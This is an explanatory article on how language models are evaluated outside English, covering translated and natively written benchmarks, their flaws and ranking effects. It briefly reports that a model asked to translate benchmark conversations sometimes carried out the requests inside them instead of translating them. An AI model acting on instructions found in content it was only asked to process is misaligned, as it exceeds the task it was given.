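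English scores did little to distinguish the 42 models tested. The largest model in each family scored between 98% and 99.5% in English before chat training. Of these, OLMo2 32B had the highest English score but the lowest average over all 101 languages, at 82.7%. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had the highest average, at 90.2% each. Llama 3 70B scored 97.8% on the best-resourced tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the 60% with the least text online.

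Models with only about 125 million parameters, each trained on a single language, significantly outperformed all the large multilingual models in 14 languages. Chat training, the later stage that turns a model into the assistant people talk to, lowered grammar scores by about 3 points on average.

Part of the problem is that models keep frequent words whole but split rare ones into several tokens. Because English dominates most training text, words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. Jumelet and colleagues found that a model was more likely to prefer the wrong verb form when the right one split into more tokens. The scoring method may account for some of this, since a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token usually lowers it.

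Subject-verb agreement is also one of the easier parts of grammar, and the test leans towards Indo-European languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate, calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" because the tiny models already average 95.8% on European languages. Tests written for one language, such as *RuBLiMP* (2024) for Russian, test grammar in more depth. A Japanese test draws its pairs from articles on Japanese syntax, and models have scored as low as 17% on some constructions, far worse than guessing.

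### Safety outside English

MuBench, the Language Proficiency Monitor and AfroBench don't measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that few developers report any multilingual safety evaluation, so refusal rates in most languages are unpublished. Accuracy can't substitute for refusal rates. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, the Global-MMLU average rose slightly, but the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

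AfroBench does test a related skill, recognising hate speech, in tweets in 15 African languages. Models must decide whether a tweet is hateful, merely abusive, or neither. GPT-4o scored 63.5, or 69.3 after seeing five labelled examples, while a smaller model trained on labelled tweets scored 77.2. One Yoruba tweet called the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest peoples, brainless. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it as abuse, apparently because of the insult, and missed that the target was an entire ethnic group. After seeing five labelled examples, it answered correctly. A company that uses a model to filter abuse could easily miss such errors if it checked the filter only in English.

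### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement comes from how much text each language has online. Among the African languages in AfroBench's smaller version, models did best in Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes of web text in the estimate that Ojo and colleagues used, and worst in Wolof, with about 5 megabytes. Anthropic's table ends with Yoruba and doesn't include Wolof. Its near-perfect figures for Spanish and Hindi are weak evidence about languages with a small fraction of their text.

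The type of task matters nearly as much. These are AfroBench's results on five tasks, with the 14 African languages averaged:

| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African languages | Llama 3.1 70B, English | Llama 3.1 70B, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a sentence | 89.2 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 61.9 |
| Purpose of a request | 86.2 | 78.4 | 84.5 | 36.9 |
| Inference | 89.2 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 38.4 |
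| MMLU questions | 88.0 | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| School mathematics | 88.8 | 57.3 | 86.8 | 26.5 |

A model can often guess a sentence's topic from one or two familiar words, but it has to understand all of a word problem to solve it. In one Yoruba problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five of them don't grow. GPT-4o missed the last part and answered 30. After seeing eight solved problems in Yoruba, it worked through every step and got 25. Solved examples raised its average on the whole mathematics test from 49.8 to 54.7. GPT-4o could already do the arithmetic, and for some problems it needed only a little help to apply it in Yoruba, but most of the gap with English remained.

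Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably, at least on exam questions. GPT-4o's average on the MMLU questions in African languages was 72% of its English score, while Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yoruba. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different selections of questions and languages, but the improvement is too large for these differences alone to explain. The figures above for mathematics, grammar and hate speech come from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer models may well have improved on them too.

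The newest models still differ in how well their English performance carries over to other languages, though. Relative to their own English scores, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, are less than 2 points apart in Spanish but 11.5 points apart in Yoruba.

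## Can English tests simply be translated?

Anthropic's near-perfect scores in Bengali and Swahili come from Global-MMLU, a translated English test. Their value depends on the quality of the translation and on whether American exam questions are worth asking in Bengali. Translation is the quickest way to fill a gap in coverage, and it works fairly well for mathematics and school science but badly for questions about local facts. A machine translation that stays close to the English can also make a model look better in another language than it is.

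XNLI, from 2018, set the pattern for translated tests. It is an inference test, with sentence pairs like the hummingbird example in GLUE. Human translators put the English test into 14 other languages, including Urdu, Swahili and Vietnamese. Each translated pair keeps the label of the English original, so nobody has to label it again. Researchers call a test with the same items in every language a parallel test. If the translations are equally good, a model's lower score in Urdu than in French can't be due to harder questions.

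Machine translation makes translating tests cheap enough to cover languages that no one would otherwise pay to include. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) used NLLB, a freely available translation model, to translate XNLI and three other tests into 198 languages. The wider coverage showed that the original tests were biased, because their few low-resource languages tend to be ones that models handle relatively well. On XCOPA, where a model picks the likelier of two causes or effects, the multilingual model BLOOMz averaged 63.0% on the low-resource languages in the original test but 54.3% on the larger set, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

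### From the English original to a finished test

Builders first choose which test to translate, and a good translation can't fix a poor choice. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic tests, discusses a set of American grade-school science questions machine-translated into Icelandic. It argues that even a perfect translation would be a doubtful test of Icelandic, just as it would be odd to give the questions to Icelandic pupils without adapting them.

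In Wu and colleagues' survey, 13.2% of the benchmarks relied on human translators and at least 19.4% on software, most often Google Translate (8.8%) or OpenAI's GPT models (5.0%). Unlike older software, a language model may follow instructions in the text instead of translating them. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Russian company T-Tech adapted three English tests for its own models. One of them, MultiChallenge, consists of long conversations full of requests. When the team asked a model to translate a whole conversation, it sometimes carried out the requests instead, so the team had it translate one turn at a time, with the earlier turns as context.

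The translations then need checking. At T-Tech, a separate model call compared each translated turn with the English and sent faulty ones back for up to five rounds of revision, after which human experts verified every translation. People did all the translating for the longest conversations, which average about 2,300 words. For a test of function calling, in which a model operates software by filling in a function's name and values, the team also ran five public models on the Russian version. Annotators then reviewed the items on which the models disagreed much more than they had in English, since the translation may have caused the added disagreement.

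Checking every item by hand is expensive, so some teams use software to find which translations most need human review. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) applies several automatic measures to EU20, a set of English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible continuation for a passage, had the most mistranslation, and ARC, a school science test, had the least. Longer texts generally had worse translations. The automatic measures are also models and have their own biases.

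The fourth step is localisation, which means changing names, facts, units or rules to fit the new language and place. MultiChallenge has 273 scoring rules. Most concern meaning, and T-Tech left them in English because its model judge could apply them to Russian answers. The other 44 depended on exact wording, such as by requiring a "Yes" or "No" or forbidding a particular word, so annotators rewrote them to match the Russian conversations.

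Last, native speakers read the finished items. They are best placed to notice stilted wording, especially if they can't see the English original, because a reader who can see it already knows what an unclear sentence is supposed to mean.

### How items go wrong

Translationese is the unnatural wording that translation leaves in a text, usually because the translator followed the source too closely. Rajaee and colleagues give an XNLI pair in which the English sentences are "I'm covering the same stuff" and "I'm talking about the same things they did". The Spanish machine translation of the first begins *Estoy cubriendo*, which copies the English verb. The model judge they used to find errors marked this wording as a minor fault.

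The second sentence has a worse problem. In English, "did" most naturally stands for "talked about", though it could also refer to things that people carried out. The Spanish *las mismas cosas que ellos hicieron* can only refer to things they did or made. An inference label can depend on this difference, so the English label may no longer be correct for the translation.

Translation can also reveal the answer to a test question. In "The sofa won't go through the door because it is too wide," a model has to know something about sofas and doors to tell what "it" refers to. In French, *canapé* (sofa) is masculine and *porte* (door) is feminine, so a model can tell from the masculine pronoun *il* alone that the sofa is too wide.

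Some errors are cruder. The Icelandic case study found a half-translated item with the wrong Icelandic word for "protist", a kind of single-celled organism. A model that knows the biology could fail such an item, and its developers would attribute the failure to poor Icelandic.

Bad translations tend to lower scores, but smooth ones can raise them. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 models trained to return a probability for each possible answer. The models answered the same items from XNLI and from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, in three versions: the English original, the published human translation, and a new machine translation by a language model. On XNLI they averaged 91.2% in English, 87.1% on the machine translation and 81.2% on the human one. On Belebele they averaged 98.8%, 97.7% and 94.1%. The machine translation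 was easier than the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12.

The effect was largest where models performed worst. On Belebele, models scored 15.3 points lower in Tamil than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the model's translation. A developer who used only the model's translation would therefore report less than half the gap.

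Du and colleagues think language models stay close to the English source, which makes their translations easier for other models to follow than text written by people. The experiment can't rule out that human translators also changed the meaning of some items, so that the English label no longer fits and a sensible answer is marked wrong. Reviewers would have to check the items that models get right in one version and wrong in the other to tell how much each explanation contributes.

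### Moving an instruction test into Russian

IFEval shows why localisation can matter even when a test contains almost no facts. Its 541 English prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as including certain keywords or formatting the answer in a particular way. T-Tech's annotators translated the prompts by hand, rewording them to sound natural in Russian while keeping the intent of each one.

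But the checking programs needed changes too. If a prompt requires the letter "n" at least five times and the translator leaves that letter unchanged, the program finds no Latin "n" in a Cyrillic answer, so a model that writes good Russian fails. The problem is harder to spot with letters like the Latin "c" and the Cyrillic "с", which look the same on a screen but are stored as different characters. Tsymboi and colleagues replaced the Latin letters in such prompts with Cyrillic counterparts, so that the program still tests whether the model can control its spelling.

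They report that the adaptation was fairly straightforward because most of IFEval doesn't depend on word endings. This holds for rules about paragraphs or bullet points, but keywords are harder. The Russian word for "book" is *книга*, which becomes *книгу* when it is the object of a verb, and a program looking for the exact string *книга* would miss it. Tsymboi and colleagues similarly note, when discussing their training data, that Russian grammar and free word order give a single English-style rule many valid forms.

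Other languages have needed different changes. For Japanese, *M-IFEval* (2025) leaves out the rules about capital letters, which Japanese lacks, and the rules about the number of words. A Finnish version in *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) leaves out the 31 prompts that call for an answer in a language other than English, because the model being tested handled only English and Finnish, and keeps the other 510. Scores called "IFEval" in Russian, Japanese and Finnish therefore come from different sets of instructions, and small differences between them mean little. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which covers 14 Indian languages, keeps translated and locally grounded prompts in separate parts, so users can at least see which kind a score comes from.

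### Global MMLU

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to repair a translated test. The team first translated MMLU into 41 languages with Google Translate. They chose it over GPT-3.5, which had produced an earlier 26-language version, because its output was closer to professional translations and varied less in quality between languages. Native speakers then compared each translation with the English and either accepted or edited it. For ten languages, the team used a professional translation that OpenAI had already published.

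| Where the text comes from | Human work | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional translation | All 14,042 questions | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Google Translate with edits by paid professionals | 789 questions edited per language | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
| Google Translate with edits by volunteers | At least 50 questions per language | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
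| Google Translate alone | None | Chichewa, Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish |

People translated only a minority of Global MMLU, though Wu and colleagues describe it as human-translated. Between the ten professional translations and reviewers' 7,565 edits, people wrote or changed the wording of roughly a quarter of the translated questions. Of the five languages Wu and colleagues tested, only Chinese and German have a full human translation. The Russian version is almost entirely Google's translation.

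This also affects how to read Anthropic's results. The six languages in the earlier table of Claude scores all had professional translation work, but the 42-language average includes Igbo and Chichewa, which had none.

The volunteer-edited versions leave room for improvement. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) presents an automated translation method and compares its Ukrainian MMLU with Global MMLU's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the new version better for 8,750 questions and the older one better for 2,016, with the rest tied. The researchers chose a Gemini model because GPT models had done the translating, and a model may favour its own family's style. Gemini may still favour text written by language models in general, and Du's results suggest that questions written this way are also easier for models to answer.

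#### Which questions depend on culture

Even a well-translated question about American voters still tests knowledge of the United States. To find out how many MMLU questions have this problem, Singh and colleagues recruited 200 annotators to read 2,850 of them in English, 50 from each of the test's 57 subjects. At least three people judged each question, marking whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators applied the same tag.

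By this standard, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. The share ranged from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture. Among the regions, North America accounted for 64.5% and Europe for 20.4%. One question concerns the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American rules for business transactions, and another concerns a prehistoric stone-tool tradition in the Arctic.

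The guidelines used a broad definition, counting Hume's philosophy and logical fallacies as Western cultural knowledge, although a philosophy student in Seoul would be expected to know both. A question about the details of American contract law is much less useful there. The 28% includes both kinds of question, so it is probably an overestimate of how much of MMLU is irrelevant to people elsewhere.

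#### What happens to the rankings

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full sample in each language, then separately on the sensitive questions and on the rest. They report that, averaged across languages, the models moved a combined 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the rest, or about half a place and a quarter of a place per model. The change was largest in Chinese, where 12 of the 14 models moved by a total of 16 places.

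Even this modest difference may have little to do with culture. The other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them will naturally be closer to the full ranking. The humanities also make up 56% of the sensitive questions but only 10% of the rest, so a model that is relatively strong in mathematics will lose places on the sensitive set regardless of what it knows about America. This may be why the Qwen 2.5 models dropped in most languages, including English, where no translation was involved.

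Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version, allows a fairer comparison, with 200 culturally sensitive and 200 other questions per language, drawn in equal numbers from each subject. Seven open-weight models were tested in 15 languages. The published rank changes add up to 40 places on the sensitive half and 56 on the other half, the reverse of the original pattern. With only 200 questions in each half, much of this movement is probably noise. Models did score lower on the sensitive half, and their scores varied more between languages. There is therefore better evidence that cultural questions make a test harder and its results less even across languages than that they change how models rank.

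Global MMLU identifies the imported questions but doesn't replace them. Users can leave them out to make the test fairer, but it will still contain nothing about the places where the language is spoken.

### Do machine-translated tests rank models correctly?

Many users care more about which model ranks first than about exact scores. A flawed translation would still be useful to them if it lowered every model's score equally.

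Rajaee and colleagues' paper, presented at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), addresses the slightly different question of how much results differ between human and machine translations of the same test. The average difference across its four tests was about 2.6 points (the paper's introduction gives a figure under 1.5), but some differences were much larger. On a story-completion test in Burmese, the multilingual model Aya scored 94% on the human translation and 86% on the machine translation. On XCOPA in Quechua, the older model XLM-R scored higher on the machine translation, with 59% compared with 49% on the human one.

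The paper also reports high rank correlations between the two versions, from 0.77 to 0.99. These compare the order of one model's scores across languages. If Aya does better in Spanish than in Swahili on the human translation, for example, it usually does so on the machine translation too. The study used only three model families, too few to test whether machine-translated tests rank models correctly.

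Rajaee and colleagues also tried to improve the translations by using a model to find errors and dropping items with more than two serious ones. They say this narrowed the gap with human translation in most cases, but in their published figures it did so in 12 of 35 combinations of test and language, made no difference in 19, and widened the gap in four.

Other studies do compare models, with mixed results. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests seven models on a machine-translated benchmark and on a human-corrected version of it. The corrections affected all seven in much the same way, so the uncorrected version was good enough for comparing them, though slightly less precise. *SEA-BED* (2025) tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It reaches the opposite conclusion for Southeast Asian languages. Machine-made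 datasets lowered the scores of four of the five leading models and changed how the five ranked.

Singh and colleagues compared models' performance on human and machine translations of the sensitive questions, which helps explain why the results differ. In French, models generally did better on the human translation. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translation, while Aya Expanse 32B did about equally well on both. Singh and colleagues suspect that many models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text and so handle such text better. If so, a machine-translated Yoruba test biases the ranking towards these models over models trained on text written by Yoruba speakers.

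Even a ranking that survives translation may not match the ranking on questions written locally. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested 29 models on MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages, translated by the software DeepL, and on tests written in those languages. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

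Agreement reached 0.89 on tests that share much of MMLU's school and professional curriculum, meaning that the two tests put about 94% of the pairs in the same order. On *SwedishFacts*, which covers Swedish people and events, agreement was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order.

High agreement is partly to be expected, because the models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score still helped to predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons, most of all for Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, and the evidence was marginal in two. The translated score did not significantly improve the prediction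 for SwedishFacts. That is the only test in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so the format may explain some of the difference.

### Agreement with users' preferences

Wu and colleagues instead judged several multilingual tests by how closely their rankings of 30 models matched the end-of-2024 ranking on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. They measured the match with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For Chinese, they added CMMLU, which consists of questions from real Chinese exams.

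| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.410 | 0.483 | 0.588 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| Global MMLU | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| CMMLU (native) | 0.682 | – | – | – | – |
| ARC (school science) | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.711 |

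Wu and colleagues conclude that human translation helps, because Global MMLU matches users' preferences better than machine-translated MMLU in every language. But the improvement is at most 0.028, and it is largest in Russian, where people edited almost nothing, so human translation is unlikely to be the cause.

They also conclude that native tests are better than translated ones, since CMMLU's correlation in Chinese was 0.682, against 0.473 and 0.487 for the two translated MMLUs. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 models. A standard approximation, which takes artanh(ρ) ± 1.96/√(30 − 3) and converts the results back, gives 95% intervals of about 0.15 to 0.72 for Global MMLU and 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU, which overlap a great deal. A paired comparison could be more decisive because the same 30 models took both tests, but the published difference is only suggestive, and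 it comes from a single language.

The rest of the table suggests that a test's subject matters more than whether it was translated. ARC and MGSM are also translations, and both agree with users better than CMMLU does. XNLI, which human translators produced, agrees worst in Chinese and French. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning survives translation better because it depends less on language, while inference depends on shades of meaning that are easily lost. But their table has no English column, so it can't show whether translation lowered MMLU's and XNLI's agreement with users or whether it was already low in English.

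## What do tests written from local sources measure that translations miss?

Even without its culturally sensitive questions, Global MMLU can't measure knowledge that Bengali speakers have and English speakers mostly lack. Testing that knowledge requires local sources. Test builders can ask speakers what they want to know, ask people who know the local culture to write about it, or collect exams set by local schools and licensing bodies. On these tests, even strong models do markedly worse on facts recorded mainly in local-language sources. Some models answer questions about a place better when asked in its own language, while others do better in English.

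### Questions from people who want the answer

*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) contains 204,000 questions with labelled answers in 11 languages, including Telugu, Finnish and Swahili, all collected without translation. The team showed each question writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that the snippet left open and the writer wanted answered. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet, so someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then searched Wikipedia in the same language and took the top article. Annotators marked the paragraph that answered the question and the shortest stretch of text that would work as an answer, or recorded that the article had none.

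The people who wrote TyDi QA's questions didn't know the answers, which makes the questions harder to answer by matching words. In SQuAD, a popular English reading test, people wrote questions while looking at the passage, so they tended to reuse its words, and a program can find many answers by matching them. Clark and colleagues counted the words that a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer. The Russian average was 0.16 in TyDi QA and 1.13 in XQuAD, which consists of SQuAD items that people translated into ten languages. The gap was similar in English (0.38 and 1.52), where no translation was involved, so most of the extra overlap comes from how people wrote the English questions, and translators carried it into the other languages.

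Native questions also contain grammar that simple word matching can't handle. One Russian question asks how far Uranus is from Earth using the forms *Уран* and *Земли*, while the article with the answer uses different case forms, *Ураном* and *Землёй*. The topics differ too. One Bengali question asks about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts seldom mention.

Multilingual BERT averaged an F1 of 63.1 at finding the right paragraph, compared with 79.9 for people. The human figure is probably too low, because the team scored one annotator's choice against only two others, and a question can have several good answers.

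The share of TyDi QA questions that have an answer depends on each language's Wikipedia. Annotators found an answering paragraph for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Swahili ones. For most Swahili questions, TyDi QA can therefore test only whether a model recognizes that the article has no answer. Many of the questions also concern facts known everywhere, such as who invented the days of the week. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a natively written test can still contain little local culture, and they give factual questions drawn from Wikipedia as an example.

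### Questions about everyday life

Much of what people know about their own country never appears in an encyclopedia. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this knowledge with questions like "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" At least two native annotators from each of 16 countries and regions proposed questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. The team removed any that made sense in only one place, leaving 500 to ask everywhere. Native speakers translated these into the local languages, 13 including English.

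Five people from each place then answered every question. They had to have lived in that place for more than half their lives, with some exceptions for North Korea. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any answer the annotators gave. This is generous, but questions about everyday culture seldom have one right answer. On average, 3.16 of the five annotators gave the most common answer to a question.

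Asking the same questions everywhere makes places easier to compare, but some questions don't suit every place. Annotators in Northern Nigeria answered "I don't know" about 1.9 times per question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. These answers were most common for questions about sports and holidays, probably because some of the sports and holidays are little known outside the places where the questions were proposed.

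Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, which averaged 79.2% on questions about the United States asked in English. On questions asked in the local language, they averaged 69.1% for Spain, 50.8% for Iran, 21.2% for Northern Nigeria and 12.2% for Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best of the 16, scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean. A test that treats Korean as belonging to one place would miss this gap. When reviewers read a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea, most reflected a South Korean view, and 18% used words found only in the South.

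The Ethiopian figure is harder to interpret because the models may know little about Ethiopia or may be unable to read Amharic. Models did better in English than in the local language for places where people speak Amharic, Azerbaijani or Sundanese, and better in the local language for Spain and China. So some of the failure in Amharic comes from the language. Some may also come from the scoring, because the program that compares answers can mark a correct answer wrong if it has a different word ending.

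OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that relies on experts instead. A group of 261 experts, including journalists, scholars, artists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu film actor, wrote 2,278 questions about Indian culture. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, law and literature, in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question requires reasoning and a full answer, so its author also wrote a rubric that lists and weights the points a good answer should include or avoid. A model checks which points an answer satisfies, and the score is their share of the available weight. If a rubric has points worth 5, 3 and 2, satisfying the first two gives a score of 80%.

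OpenAI kept a question in IndQA only if most of its own strongest models at the time, such as GPT-4o and o3, failed to answer it acceptably. This leaves newer models room to improve, but it makes a low score weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary questions about India. The filter also puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage to its rivals', as the company acknowledges. OpenAI recommends using IndQA to track one family of models over time and warns against comparing scores across languages, since each language has different questions.

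### Questions from local exams

Exams are the easiest source of native questions because someone has already written the questions and decided the answers. They also cover the history, law and literature that a country expects its people to know. CMMLU, the native test in Wu and colleagues' comparison, applied this approach to Chinese. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) traces how the approach spread to other languages. EXAMS (2020) drew on high-school exams in 16 languages, and the first INCLUDE (2024) covered 44 languages.

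INCLUDE-2.0 has over 220,000 four-choice questions covering 91 languages in 86 countries. Native speakers and regional associations helped the team find school and university exams, professional certificates, and licence tests for activities such as driving and seafaring. Software extracted the questions, and native speakers corrected errors and removed items that depended on pictures or tables. About 78% of the questions are new, and the rest come from existing public benchmarks in high-resource languages.

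Romanou and colleagues record each question's country as well as its language, which gives 127 language-country pairs. Spanish questions come from 20 countries and Arabic ones from eight, while questions from India cover 14 languages and those from Nigeria 13. The test includes 32 African languages, some as small as Jju and Tyap.

One drawback of exams, which BLEnD avoids, is that an authority decides which answers are correct. Some INCLUDE-2.0 questions concern disputed history or religious and political positions, and a model that gives a minority's view is marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues advise reading a correct answer as a match with a stated regional context, not as proof that the view is right.

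### Four types of knowledge

The team also labelled each question by the kind of knowledge it requires. Speed limits and folk dances are both specific to a place, but a model can fail questions about them for different reasons.

| Type | What determines the answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local | A law of physics, a problem in formal logic |
| Region-conditional | The rules or conventions of the country in question | A speed limit, the voting age |
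| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, recorded in widely available sources | A capital city, a major treaty |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, recorded mainly in local-language or specialist sources | A traditional instrument, a little-known local historical figure |

GPT-5.5 labeled each item by working through a set of questions in order. An item is region-conditional if its answer would change with the country or legal system. Otherwise, it is region-agnostic if its subject is universal. A fixed fact about a place is region-anchored if English or other international reference works usually cover it, and region-embedded if they don't. Because the region-conditional check comes first, any question about one country's law gets that label, however easy the law is to look up.

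Romanou and colleagues tested four commercial models, which they call frontier models although all four now have newer successors, and 20 open-weight ones. These are the average scores when models read each question in its original language, with every language given the same weight:

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
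| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |

Every model did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by an average of 14.5 points for the four commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight ones. Both types ask for fixed facts about a place, so the main difference is meant to be where people have written the facts down. A model may know a country's capital and wars but not its instruments or cooking.

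The 14.5-point gap is between the commercial models' best and worst question types. Their average drop from region-agnostic to region-embedded questions is only about 8 points. These models do better on well-documented facts about a place than on universal subjects such as mathematics and science, which also require reasoning. The team ran the two GPT models at a low reasoning setting, which may have lowered their scores on those subjects.

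Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, had the highest score in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, though the lead was statistically significant in only eight. In some languages the ranking means very little. In Oromo, an Ethiopian language with 993 questions in the test, guessing would score 25%, while the top model, a small Gemma 3, scored 27.0% and Gemini scored 23.3%.

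### Weak language or missing knowledge?

BLEnD's Amharic score couldn't show whether the models lacked the language or the knowledge. To separate the two, INCLUDE-2.0 used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English and tested each model on both versions. A model can answer a question correctly in both languages, only in the original, only in English, or in neither.

Take Gemini 3.5 Flash on the region-specific questions, which are all those that aren't region-agnostic. It got 78.9% right in the original language and 69.2% right in English. It was right only in the original on 13.6% of the questions and only in English on 3.8%. Subtracting 13.6 from 78.9 leaves 65.3% that it got right in both. That makes 82.7% that it got right at least once, so it failed in both languages on the remaining 17.3%. The same calculation for two open-weight models gives a very different pattern:

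| Model | Right in both | Right only in the original | Right only in English | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

An answer that is right only in English suggests that the model has the fact but couldn't interpret the original question well enough to use it, while an answer that is wrong in both languages suggests that the model doesn't have the fact. But guessing can produce both patterns. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently in each language, is wrong in both with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 and right only in English with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, which is one English-only success for every three double failures.

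For Gemini, guessing would produce an English-only success rate of about 5.8%, more than the 3.8% observed, so these successes are not evidence of weak skills in other languages. For Llama, guessing would account for about 14 of the 24 points. The other ten or so probably reflect facts that Llama learned in English and can't use in other languages.

Romanou and colleagues use region-agnostic questions as a control. Weak language should hurt a model on a physics question as much as on a question about local history, so any extra loss on the local question points to knowledge that the model can reach only through English. They compute

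Δ = D(region-specific) − D(region-agnostic)

where D is the share of a model's correct English answers that turn wrong in the original language. For Gemini, D is 9.3% on region-specific questions and 10.5% on region-agnostic ones, so Δ is −1.2 points and there is no extra loss. Among the open-weight models, Δ is positive for 16 of 20 but never above 5.8. Most of what these models lose outside English therefore comes from general difficulty with the language. Larger open-weight models scored higher overall, but the team found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap with English, which agrees with what Han and colleagues found on translated tests.

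On region-specific questions, all four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. Questions in the local language may help a strong model recall facts it learned in that language. But Gemini also scored 5.6 points higher in the original language on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should make no difference. More than half of its 9.7-point advantage on region-specific questions may therefore have another cause, such as flaws in the English translations or the presence of some of the original exam papers in its training data.

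#### Facts that no model seems to know

Romanou and colleagues call questions "knowledge-dark" when the models as a group did no better than guessing on them in either language. These make up 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions overall, but 34.2% of Ghana's and 30.0% of Nigeria's. Qatar's share is even higher, at 37.5%, but it is based on only 259 questions, compared with 5,708 for Ghana.

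These questions may not all reflect missing knowledge. The models did significantly worse than guessing on nearly half of those from Ghana. Guessing should give the right answer a quarter of the time, so a much lower rate means the models share a wrong belief or the answer key is wrong. Native speakers checked that the questions had been extracted correctly, but the original exams could have contained errors.

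The mix of exams matters too. Region-anchored and region-embedded questions make up 87% of Ghana's items but only 30% of Iran's. Exams in Ghanaian languages are probably mostly about the languages and their culture. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the whole test, with 28,000 questions. A question about spelling or word choice may make no sense in English. If a model fails the original because its Twi is weak and fails the English version because the translation is unanswerable, the method would record this as missing knowledge.

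### How reliable are the labels and translations?

GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also produced the labels and the English translations, and nobody checked all the translations. In English it ranked first on its own translations, with 71.3% to Gemini's 71.2%. Du and colleagues' results on machine translation suggest that such text may be easier for models to follow, so this small lead doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than Gemini in English.

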